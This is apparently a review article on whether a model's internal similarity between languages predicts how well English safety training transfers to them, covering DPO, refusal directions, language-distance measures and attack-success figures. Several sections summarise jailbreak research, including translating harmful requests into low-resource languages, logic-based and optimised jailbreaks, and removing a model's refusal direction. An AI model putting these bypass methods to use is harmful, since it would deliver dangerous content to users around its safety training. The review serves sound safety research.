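# Does internal language similarity predict whether safety training transfers across languages?

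## What does it mean for safety training to transfer between languages?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies release the same model to speakers of many languages, but their safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, mostly uses examples in English. Safety training transfers when it changes the model's behaviour in a language that the examples did not contain. Transfer is uneven, so the same model can refuse a request in English and fulfil it in Tajik. Most of the world's languages have little or no safety data of their own, so developers would benefit a lot from knowing in advance which ones English training will transfer to. One proposed predictor is how similarly the model represents two languages internally.

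### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a short word, or part of a longer one) in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the next prediction a little better. The people who wrote the text had many different aims, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out, and developers do not want a model to imitate all of them.

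Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. If some of the requests are harmful and are paired with refusals, the model starts to refuse.

The last stage uses comparisons. For one request there are two answers, and a person or another model marks the better one. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses these judgments to train a separate scoring model and then tunes the language model to earn high scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to skip the scoring model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), works straight from the pairs by minimising this quantity:

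loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p_ref is the probability given by a copy of the model saved before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to the saved copy. At the start the model and the copy agree, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely than it was at the start and the rejected answer becomes less likely. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on its parameters.

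What a model learns from DPO depends on the answer pairs it is trained on. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built the RefusEU dataset, in which the chosen answer to a harmful request is always a refusal and the rejected one always complies. It has more than 4,000 pairs in each of 12 European languages. They measured the result of training by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. Two classifier models label each answer, and a third model labels those on which the two disagree.

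*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) uses DPO for harmlessness training, which teaches a model to keep abuse out of its own writing. Each of the 24,576 English training examples pairs a toxic continuation of a text with a non-toxic one. Refusal training instead teaches a model to recognise requests it should decline. Both count as safety training, but there is no reason to assume they transfer equally well to other languages.

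### Why the examples are mostly English

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly society, and excluded the 28% that were off topic. Papers on English alone outnumbered those that covered any other language by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as many studies as English. Half of the English-only papers (50.6%) don't name the language studied.

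Most open safety datasets are also in English only. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 144 published up to December 2024 and found 113 in English only and 10 in Chinese only. Most of the 144 are for testing models, and few are for training them. Research on other languages also consists mostly of testing. Of the 43 studies reviewed in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), 86% only ran benchmarks and 11 proposed any remedy. The review calls the belief that safety learned in a well-supported language will generalise to others "largely untested". A second review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), narrowed about 1,500 papers to 50 and found that most methods still assume the data available in a large language.

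Even multilingual datasets can cover a language less well than their overall size suggests. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 of them for Hausa, Swahili and French, assessing each language separately. A dataset described as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain only a few hundred prompts for one small language, machine-translated and checked by a single person.

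All of this describes published work, and companies' internal safety data could look different. The closest to direct evidence comes from Yong and colleagues, who looked at 24 highly ranked models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty of the models had broad multilingual support, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) still describes most deployed models as relying on safety tools centred on English.

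A language's resource level is how much text and tooling it has. Many studies call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Joshi and colleagues (2020) proposed another measure, which also accounts for labelled data and sorts languages into classes from 0 to 5. The two measures can disagree. Onuoha and colleagues note that Swahili is low-resource by its share of the web, but they place it in the middle tier because researchers have built a fair number of datasets for it. The number of speakers is a poor guide to resource level by either measure. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) collects figures that put Yoruba, with 47 million speakers, in class 2 and Belarusian, with about 5 million, in class 3.

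### The same request in two languages

A language model splits the English question "How do I boil an egg?" and its German version, "Wie koche ich ein Ei?", into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises them based on the surrounding words. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. In the early layers, the hidden states for "egg" and "Ei" mostly reflect two different strings of letters. In the middle layers, they reflect something closer to the shared meaning, a request for cooking instructions. In the final layers, the hidden states are used to predict the next word of the answer, so the English and German ones become less similar again.

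Researchers can compare two sentences by averaging each sentence's hidden states across all its tokens at one layer, as *LinguaMap* (2026) does, and measuring how closely the two averages point in the same direction. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a sentence and its translation have more similar hidden states than two unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes the same pattern, with more language-specific processing near the input and output.

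Shared internal representations are the main reason to expect safety training to transfer. When Anthropic researchers asked their model Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal features for smallness and for opposites became active each time, and the model put the answer into the language of the question only afterwards. Such sharing doesn't have to center on English, since Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of structure in models they had trained without any English. If a model also has a shared representation of "this person wants help with a crime", safety training in English can teach the model to refuse when that representation is active, and a German request that activates it should then trigger refusal too.

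Something like this happens with harmlessness training. Li and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt from mGPT, a small multilingual model, and counted how often at least one was toxic. Training only on English examples reduced that rate from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. The reduction was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

There are also good reasons why transfer might fail. A model that has read little text in a language may never have connected that language to its shared concepts. Lemofouet and colleagues find that most studies attribute weak transfer to uneven pretraining, and *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) cites work by Neplenbroek and colleagues in which how well English detoxification transferred to another language varied with the amount of pretraining text in that language. Poor tokenization adds to the problem, because splitting methods that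 suit English can break a word in an unfamiliar script or a language with rich grammar into many fragments, which makes it harder for the model to recover the sentence's meaning.

Safety training may also teach a model habits specific to English, such as reacting to particular English words or refusing with a fixed English sentence. In tests by Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b almost always refused with one stock English sentence, whatever the language of the prompt. It was still safe, with an ASR at or below 2% in all 12 languages. English-only DPO evidently taught a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, something about language as well as refusal, since the share of its answers in the language of the prompt dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

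### Three things that go by the name of transfer

Researchers use the word for three different measurements, and much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from mixing them.

Baseline safety is how often a finished model refuses harmful requests in a given language. Measuring it requires a set of translated prompts but no further training. Ivanova tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that it complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 92.0% in Tajik.

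Training transfer is the change that safety training in a source language causes in a model's behavior in a target language. Measuring it requires comparing the model before and after that training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) takes this approach with its "safety gain", which compares an aligned model with its unaligned counterpart in each language.

Direction transfer, which involves no training, is the effect that a refusal direction from one language has on prompts in another. To find a refusal direction, researchers take a model's average hidden state for harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. Adding the direction to the hidden states while the model runs tends to produce refusals, and removing it tends to prevent them. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance in Tajik fell from 92% to 43%. So the model had some mechanism for refusal that could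 work on Tajik prompts, though those prompts seldom activated it.

Baseline safety and training transfer are the easiest to confuse. Li and colleagues contrast their success with the "limited" transfer of refusal training, but some of the studies they cite, such as a 2023 test of GPT-4, tested finished models. A poor score in a finished model does not show what English training did, because nobody outside the company knows how the model would have behaved without English training or which other languages the company trained it on.

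Latvian shows how much the two measurements can differ. Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B has an ASR of 0.6% in English and 34.6% in Latvian on the RefusEU test, which looks like a failure to transfer. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani took a version of the model with its refusal direction removed and trained it on 2,889 English pairs. Its ASR in Latvian fell from 53.9% to 6.2%, a result that could not have been predicted from the released model's score. The result still calls for caution, because the model had learned to refuse before, so the English pairs may have revived that behaviour instead of teaching it anew, and because the test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts.

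The separation is complete in this invented case. Suppose a developer safety-trains a model in English only, then tests it in three other languages, P, Q and R. Each rate is the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and falls are in percentage points.

| Language | ASR before training | ASR of the finished model | Fall from training | ASR with the English refusal direction added | Further fall from the direction |
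|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| Q | 90 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 5 |
| R | 85 | 75 | 10 | 15 | 60 |

P has the best baseline safety, Q the most training transfer and R the most direction transfer. P's good score comes largely from its baseline, perhaps because the model writes P so badly that its answers are useless to a criminal. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that safety tests in poorly supported languages often pick up this kind of basic grammatical failure. English training barely improved safety in R, but the model does refuse in R when a researcher activates refusal directly.

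A study's conclusions can also depend on whether it ranks languages by the drop in harmful answers in points or as a proportion. P and R both improved by 10 points, but that removed a third of P's harmful answers and only about an eighth of R's.

### The question, stated precisely

The outcome to predict is training transfer. For a given model, a source language s and a target language t:

training transfer from s to t = ASR in t before safety training in s − ASR in t after it

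Baseline safety and direction transfer are useful evidence about this quantity, but neither can stand in for it.

Four measures might predict how well safety training transfers from a source language s to a target language t. Internal similarity is how alike the model's hidden states are for the same content in s and t. It must be measured before safety training, because afterwards it could partly result from the transfer it is meant to predict. Typological distance is how much the two languages differ in structural features such as word order, grammar and sounds. Genealogical distance is how far apart they are on the tree of language families. Resource level describes a single language rather than a pair, so if English is always the source, only the target's resource level varies.

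These predictors tend to be correlated. Many of the languages with the most web text are European relatives of English, and a model that has read a lot of both is likely to represent them similarly. In a study of English, German, French and Spanish, almost any of these predictors would look good. To tell them apart, a study needs languages for which they make different predictions. Tajik is Indo-European, like English, but has little digital text, while Korean is unrelated to English but has far more. English safety training should help Tajik more if family relationship matters most, and Korean more if resource level does. Either language could be more similar to English internally, depending on the model.

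To be the best predictor, internal similarity has to forecast how well safety training transfers more accurately than the other three predictors, in languages that weren't used to fit the forecast. It should also improve forecasts that already account for resource level, meaning how much text a language has. If it only reflects resource level, developers could count web pages instead. But internal similarity can vary between models for the same pair of languages, while the other three predictors stay the same. It is therefore the only one of the four that could explain why the same English training helps Latvian in one model and does little for it in another.

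## How is the distance between two languages measured, on paper and inside a model?

Typological and genealogical distances come from databases about languages and don't require running a model. Researchers measure internal similarity by giving a particular model the same sentences in different languages and comparing its hidden states. Both approaches involve choices that can affect which of two languages counts as closer to English, and therefore which measure seems to predict safety transfer best.

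### Languages as rows of ones and zeros

The usual source of typological distances is URIEL, a database that Littell, Mortensen and colleagues described in *URIEL and lang2vec* (2017). They merged several linguistic reference works and turned the contents into yes-or-no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Here are four of the features for three languages (an adposition is a word like "in" or "under"):

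| Language | Subject before verb | Subject after verb | Adposition before noun | Adposition after noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Malagasy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kazakh | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a vector, and the distance between two languages is the angle between their vectors, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

distance(u, v) = (2/π) × arccos( u·v / (|u| × |v|) )

The term u·v is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, |u| is the length of the vector u, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle. English and Malagasy each have two 1s and share one of them, so the cosine is 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and the distance is 0.67. English and Kazakh are also 0.67 apart. Malagasy and Kazakh share no 1s, so they are 90 degrees apart, at the maximum distance of 1. Only shared 1s bring languages closer, so a feature that both languages lack has no effect on the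 distance.

URIEL's documentation gives two conflicting distance formulas. In *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024) recomputed the published distances to find out which one was used, and found that the formula above reproduced between 93% and 99% of them, depending on the type of feature. They also found that 31% of the 4,005 languages had no typological data. The published distances fit a procedure that puts a 0 wherever a value is missing but fills a completely empty row with 1s, so any two languages with no typological data look identical.

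*URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) extends URIEL with five more databases. It puts Croatian and Serbian, which many linguists count as one language, at a distance of 0.00, where URIEL had 0.90. But 87% of its values are still missing. Users can leave out pairs of languages with no data in common, or have an algorithm estimate the missing values. To test the algorithms, Khan and colleagues hid a fifth of the known values. The best one, SoftImpute, got 89% of them right, against 80% for using averages, though it missed 27% of the features that a language had. URIEL+ also has more features for grammar (607) than for sounds (193), and it has no information about scripts.

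Estimated values make it harder to compare typological and genealogical distance as predictors. Littell and colleagues filled URIEL's gaps from the ten nearest languages, judged by family, location and known features. Slovak had no syntactic features in their sources, so its syntactic values would come largely from relatives like Czech. For a poorly documented language, typological distance can therefore partly measure genealogical distance. Many poorly documented languages also have little text and no safety data.

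### Portuguese, Bulgarian and Spanish

*Além da Distância Linguística* (Da Silva and Westphall, 2026) uses URIEL+ distances to study jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In its table, Italian is the nearest language to Portuguese, at 0.32. Bulgarian is second at 0.38, slightly nearer than Spanish at 0.39 and Ukrainian at 0.40.

This is hard to believe, because Portuguese and Spanish speakers can often read each other's newspapers, while Bulgarian attaches its definite article to the end of the noun and has no infinitive. URIEL+ ignores vocabulary, where Portuguese and Spanish are most obviously alike, but that explains only part of the result, because their grammar is very similar too. However, the gap between 0.38 and 0.39 is only about one degree of angle, and could come from a few features that a source records for one language but not another.

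The distances for Norwegian are even stranger. It is 0.53 from Portuguese, farther than Swahili (0.48) or Arabic (0.50). It is also 0.41 from Swedish, while Danish, a very close relative of Norwegian, is only 0.25 from Swedish. The most likely cause is a problem with the Norwegian data, but Da Silva and Westphall do not state which features they included or how they filled gaps in the data, so the exact cause is unclear.

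URIEL+ can still separate broadly similar languages from broadly different ones, but small differences between its distances mean little. Most differences in this table are small. Distances from English to the twelve other languages range from 0.37 (Danish) to 0.55 (Swahili), and English is nearer to Portuguese (0.41) than to Swedish (0.45). If a study of safety training ranked languages by these distances and found no pattern, inaccurate distances could be the reason.

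### Distance on a family tree

URIEL handles families the same way as grammar, with one entry for each family and branch. In a small version with five groups, English and German both have a 1 for Indo-European, Germanic and West Germanic, so their distance is 0. Swedish shares the first two but is North Germanic, so its distance from English is 0.54. French shares only Indo-European, so its distance from English is 0.73. Languages from unrelated families have no groups in common, so their distance is always 1. Korean, Swahili and Tamil are therefore equally far from English, and this measure can't predict any difference between them.

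*Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) compares the sounds of core vocabulary across languages instead of using their family tree. This gives a graded distance even between languages from different families, although some of the resemblance between unrelated languages will come from borrowing or chance.

Ng, Khan and colleagues (*Modality Matching Matters*, 2025) object that URIEL+ gives every shared branch the same weight, whether it is as broad as Indo-European or as narrow as West Germanic, and they propose recalibrating all the distances. They place the family tree in hyperbolic space, a curved space that has exponentially more room farther from the centre, just as a tree has more branches farther from the root. They merge typological features that tend to occur together, so that closely linked facts about word order aren't counted several times. They also replace each language's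 single point on the map with the places where its speakers live. They then average the three resulting distances into a composite.

In tests of the new distances, a program used them to choose a source language for ordinary language tasks. The loss was how much worse its choice did than the best possible one. The composite did better than URIEL+ in seven of nine tests. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it cut the loss from 6.2% to 3.5%. But the loss rose from 38.1% to 46.7% on Taxi1500, a topic classification test. Most of Taxi1500's 799 target languages are low-resource, and it has more low-resource languages than any of the other tests. None of the nine tests involved safety.

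### Four ways to compare hidden states

Internal measures usually start from n sentences and their translations. At a chosen layer, let xᵢ be the vector for sentence i in one language and yᵢ the vector for its translation, each averaged over the sentence's tokens. The simplest measure is the average cosine between translations:

mean cosine = (1/n) × Σ cos(xᵢ, yᵢ)

*Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) computed cosines for 997 sentences in English and seven other languages. In the middle layers of two multilingual models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, the cosine with English was close to 0.9 for every language, including Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar that the models can barely translate. On a standard translation score, Gemma got 35.4 for German and 1.2 for Jinghpaw. So a cosine of 0.9 doesn't show that a model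 understands a language. The cosines are probably high because all the hidden states at a layer share a large component, whatever the sentence.

Sentence retrieval accuracy is stricter, because a translation has to beat the alternatives:

retrieval accuracy = share of sentences i for which cos(xᵢ, yᵢ) is larger than cos(xᵢ, yⱼ) for every other j

Guessing would succeed once in n tries, so scores are comparable only between tests with similar numbers of candidates.

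Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations among sentences. The first step is to subtract each language's average vector, x̄ or ȳ. The next is to make a table for each language with an entry for every pair of its sentences:

Kᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x̄)·(xⱼ − x̄)  and  Lᵢⱼ = (yᵢ − ȳ)·(yⱼ − ȳ)

CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

One measure of similarity between two languages inside a model is high when sentences with nearby vectors in one language have translations with nearby vectors in the other. Rotating all the vectors of one language doesn't change the measure, because their positions relative to each other stay the same.

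Other researchers count neurons, the individual units inside a layer. If A and B are the sets of neurons that are active for two languages, their Jaccard index is the number in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

*Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that Swedish and Danish share 290 language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1, which is 76.3% of the Swedish set and 74.7% of the Danish set. These percentages imply sets of about 380 and 388 neurons, with 478 distinct neurons in total, so the Jaccard index is 290/478, or 0.61. The same calculation gives 0.50 for Dutch and Afrikaans. Languages in other scripts overlap very little with Latin-script languages, so shared spelling may explain some of the overlap. It can't explain all of it, because *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) found that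 in LLaMA 3, Arabic shares more active neurons with Hebrew, a related language in a different script, than with Swahili.

### One set of vectors, several answers

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and three English sentences have the vectors (8, 0), (5, 1) and (5, −1). Their translations have the same vectors with 2 added to the second number, giving (8, 2), (5, 3) and (5, 1). The mean cosine between each sentence and its translation is 0.94, which looks excellent. But retrieval succeeds for only one of the three sentences. It fails for the second, for instance, because that sentence has the same vector as the translation of the third.

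The problem comes from the language mean, the average vector of all the sentences in a language, which is (6, 0) for English and (6, 2) for the other language. Subtracting each language's mean from its vectors leaves (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in both, so each sentence has the same vector as its translation. If the second language's vectors were also rotated by 90 degrees, to (0, 2), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), its sentences would keep the same positions relative to each other but would no longer line up with the English ones.

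| Vectors | Mean cosine | Retrieval accuracy | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.94 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| Language means removed | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Language means removed, second language turned by 90 degrees | 0 | 0 of 3 | 1 |

The last row matters for safety training because English training changes parameters that act on the vectors as they are. If another language's vectors were rotated relative to English, a refusal direction found in English would not line up with refusal in that language. Transfer could then fail even with a perfect CKA score. Cosine similarity after removing the means, or retrieval, seems the better candidate for predicting transfer.

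The measures differ just as much in real models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had each learned a single language, with no shared text or parameters. Across the 36 pairs of nine languages, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.71, but retrieval accuracy was 0.2%. Fitting one rotation per pair on translated sentences raised retrieval accuracy to 88.7% and, as expected, left CKA unchanged.

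Their other results show how much the remaining measurement choices matter. Averaging all the tokens in a sentence gave a mean CKA of 0.72 on one set of test sentences. Giving later tokens more weight raised it to 0.78, and comparing individual words lowered it to 0.38. Changing the test sentences had a smaller effect, with averages from 0.68 to 0.72. Retrieval fell from 88.7% to 77.5% when the list of candidates also included the sentences used to fit the rotation.

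Zhou and colleagues also calculated CKA after shuffling one language's sentences, so that no sentence was paired with its translation. In the middle layer, English had a CKA of 0.81 with Amharic and 0.80 with Uzbek, but the shuffled scores were 0.41 for Amharic and 0.25 for Uzbek. Much more of the Amharic score is therefore unrelated to matching meanings.

The choice of layer matters most for neuron overlap. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* distinguishes neurons that move text into a model's shared space from neurons that move it back into a particular language. Overlap between languages rises towards the middle layers for the first type and falls towards the output for the second. A study that reports only one layer could therefore make the same two languages look close or distant, depending on the layer.

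### The same languages in different models

The internal distance between two languages depends on the model, while their typological distance changes only when someone corrects the database, as happened with Croatian and Serbian. Sakajo and colleagues found lower cosines between English and the low-resource languages in Olmo 3 7B, which learned mainly from English, than in the two multilingual models they tested. Zhou and colleagues found that average CKA rose steadily across models as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language.

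Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages*, gave the translation model M2M-100 the same English sentences to translate into 81 languages. They recorded how its attention was spread over the English words and measured how far these patterns differed between languages. The distances largely reproduce the known language families. Czech and Slovak are 0.91 apart. But some related languages are far apart. Belarusian is 1.90 from its close relative Russian, and Tamil is at least 2.53 from every other language in the set, including the related language Malayalam.

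Tamil was among the languages the model translated worst, so its isolation probably reflects what the model failed to learn. A linguist would call that a measurement error, but it could help predict whether English safety training will work in Tamil, because typological databases don't record how well a model has learned a language.

### How far the two kinds agree

Internal and external distances broadly agree. *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (2026) describes how Rama and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between languages' vectors for basic words in multilingual BERT, an early multilingual model. Grouping languages by these distances largely recovered the families that linguists recognise.

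Zhou and colleagues measured the agreement. In their separately trained models, CKA was 0.81 for English and French and 0.82 for English and German, but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Across the 36 pairs, CKA had a rank correlation of −0.64 with URIEL's syntactic distance, where −1 would mean that greater distance always goes with lower similarity. The correlation was −0.44 for geographic distance, −0.37 for genealogical distance and only −0.12 for sound inventories. CKA also tended to be lower when the two models were worse at predicting text (a correlation of −0.43). After accounting for this, syntactic distance explained a further 19% of the variation in CKA.

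The agreement is real but loose. The Pearson correlation is −0.60, so syntactic distance alone accounts for a little over a third of the variation in CKA. The 36 pairs also come from only nine languages, each of which appears in eight pairs, so they provide less evidence than 36 independent pairs would. All nine languages have plenty of text, so the sample leaves out the languages where safety training is most likely to fail.

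Typological distance may also succeed partly because it is correlated with other factors. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that models reuse more of their machinery for grammar between typologically similar languages, and that URIEL's typological distance is strongly correlated with how many tokens two languages share. Shared tokens can't fully explain the reuse, because some of it occurred between languages with entirely different scripts.

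Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023), in *Identifying the Correlation Between Language Distance and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained multilingual BERT in each of 15 languages to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in the others. Accuracy in the target language had a rank correlation of −0.47 with syntactic distance and −0.39 with genealogical distance. It correlated much more strongly, at 0.75, with how much training had changed the target language's hidden states in the second-to-last layer. That change can be measured only after training, so it can't be used to predict transfer beforehand.

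The two kinds of distance give different results for Aranese, a variety of Occitan from the Pyrenees. In URIEL+, it is relatively close to English, while Chinese and Japanese are farther away. Sakajo and colleagues found the reverse inside Gemma and Qwen, using a measure more sensitive than cosine. They linked the tokens of each sentence into a tree by joining those with the most similar hidden states, then counted the edits needed to turn the English tree into the other language's. Chinese and Japanese were close to English, along with German and Indonesian. Aranese fell into a more distant group with Guarani and Jinghpaw, although it was the nearest of the three. Distance from English inside the models apparently depended first on how familiar they were with a language, and on typology only among the unfamiliar languages.

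Tokenization accounts for some of that result. In Gemma, an average test sentence has 27 tokens in English, 29 in Chinese and 46 in Aranese. Adding tokens to the English tree to match each language's count produces a distance of about 0.4 for Aranese and less than 0.1 for Chinese, even if the model organises the sentence the same way in each language.

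## How much less safe are models in languages other than English?

The safety gap between English and other languages depends mainly on the model. Some small open models refuse nearly all harmful requests in English but answer half of them in Bengali. In several commercial models the difference is only a few percentage points, and some of those models are least safe in English. These figures measure baseline safety, not how well safety training transfers across languages.

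### The first measurements

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same 520 harmful requests in English and 12 other languages. Annotators marked each answer as harmful, a refusal or unclear, a label that covered nonsense and answers that missed the point. In English, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 1% of the requests. The widely quoted figure for low-resource languages is 79%, but it combines four languages and counts a request as a success if any one of them produced a harmful answer. The rates for single languages were lower (all figures are percentages):

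| Language | Harmful | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |

The last four rows are the low-resource languages, where requests succeeded 35% of the time on average. Counting a request as successful if it worked in any of the four raises the rate to 79%. The same measure gives only 22% for four medium-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones. If GPT-4's failures in the four low-resource languages had been unrelated, the combined rate would have been 84%. The actual rate is close to that, so whether a request succeeded in Zulu was a poor guide to whether it would succeed in Scots Gaelic.

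These requests were machine-translated, which could have distorted them. For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) created the MultiJail dataset by having native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages, three at each resource level. ChatGPT's ASR was 0.6% in English and averaged 4.3% in the high-resource languages, 11.3% in the medium-resource ones and 14.9% in the low-resource ones. GPT-4's was 1.0% in English and averaged 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2% in the same three groups. These results are the source of the common claim that prompts in low-resource languages are about three times as likely to get harmful answers as prompts in high-resource ones.

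For ChatGPT, much of that pattern comes from Bengali, where the ASR was 28.3%. The other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaged about 8.3%, below the medium-resource average. With only three languages at each level, one unusual language can create a trend.

Deng and colleagues also combined the prompts with an English jailbreak. ChatGPT's ASR rose to 72% in English and averaged 81% in the other nine languages. GPT-4's rose to 28% in English and averaged 41% in the others. With the jailbreak, a language's resource level made little difference, probably because the jailbreak had a much stronger effect than the language.

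Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, tested whether web text predicts safety across the 24 official languages of the European Union. They gave five large models 100 harmful requests in each language and fitted this curve for each model:

P(harmful answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁X))

X is the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl, so a negative b₁ means that a model is less safe in languages with less web text. b₁ was −0.15 for GPT-4o and −0.19 for Mistral Large 2, both statistically significant. It was −0.10 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 and +0.06 for Llama 3.1 405B, but none of these three differed significantly from zero. If X is the natural logarithm of the percentage share, the curves predict an ASR of about 4% in English and 13% in Maltese for GPT-4o, and about 4% and 18% for Mistral Large 2.

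The lack of an effect in Claude and Gemini isn't strong evidence that resource level didn't matter for them, because both answered only about 1% of the harmful requests. With 100 requests per language, that left little variation to explain. The evidence for an effect in the other two models is also limited, because Irish and Maltese have far less web text than the other 22 languages and so strongly influence the slope. No developer claimed to support either language. Translation also inflated some rates. GPT-4o accepted 19 of a larger set of harmful prompts in Latvian, but Kanepajs and colleagues found 2 of those had become harmless in translation.

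How often the five models refused harmless requests was unrelated to how much web text exists in a language. So where harmful answers became more common in languages with less web text, the cause wasn't a general reluctance to refuse.

### Plain requests and jailbreaks

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, compared two commercial models with four open ones in ten languages. On 200 plain requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had an average ASR of 4.1% in the four high-resource languages and 4.6% in the three low-resource ones. The open models, two Qwen and two Llama, averaged 9.9% in the high-resource languages and 39.1% in the low-resource ones. Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 6% in English and 54% in Bengali, while Sonnet 4 had a higher ASR in English (6%) than in Bengali (1.5%).

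The models tended to be less safe in languages they handled badly. Their general accuracy in a language had a rank correlation of −0.70 with the attack success rate (ASR) in that language. We would expect this if safety depends on how well a model represents a language, but also if accuracy and safety both depend on the amount of training text in that language.

Atil and colleagues then tried two published jailbreaks, one based on formal logic and the other on a prompt optimised to prevent refusals. Averaging their HarmBench results over the six models gives these ASRs, in percent:

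| Type of request | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 16 | 28 |
| Logic jailbreak | 52 | 51 | 37 |
| Optimised jailbreak | 62 | 66 | 64 |

They conclude that high-resource languages are safer under plain requests and relatively more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The logic jailbreak supports this most clearly, since it raised the ASR from 7% to 58% in English but lowered it slightly in Telugu, from 32% to 29%. The optimised jailbreak removed the advantage of the high-resource languages without reversing it. These figures don't support Lemofouet and colleagues' summary of the experiment, which says that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

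A possible explanation is that a complicated prompt can mislead a model only if the model can follow it, and models follow complicated prompts best in languages they know well. If so, knowing a language well helps a model recognise plain harmful requests but also makes it more vulnerable to some jailbreaks. Studies that use similarity to English to predict safety therefore need to specify the kind of request, because greater similarity could mean safer responses to plain harmful requests but less safe responses to these jailbreaks.

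### A sudden drop, and the effect of script

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three small open models in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by amount of training data. For plainly translated requests, the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 8% in the top tier (English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French) and more than 70% in the two lower tiers, reaching 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. The other models had lower averages in the lowest tier, roughly 55% for Qwen2.5 7B and 35% for Aya Expanse 8B, which Cohere built for multilingual use.

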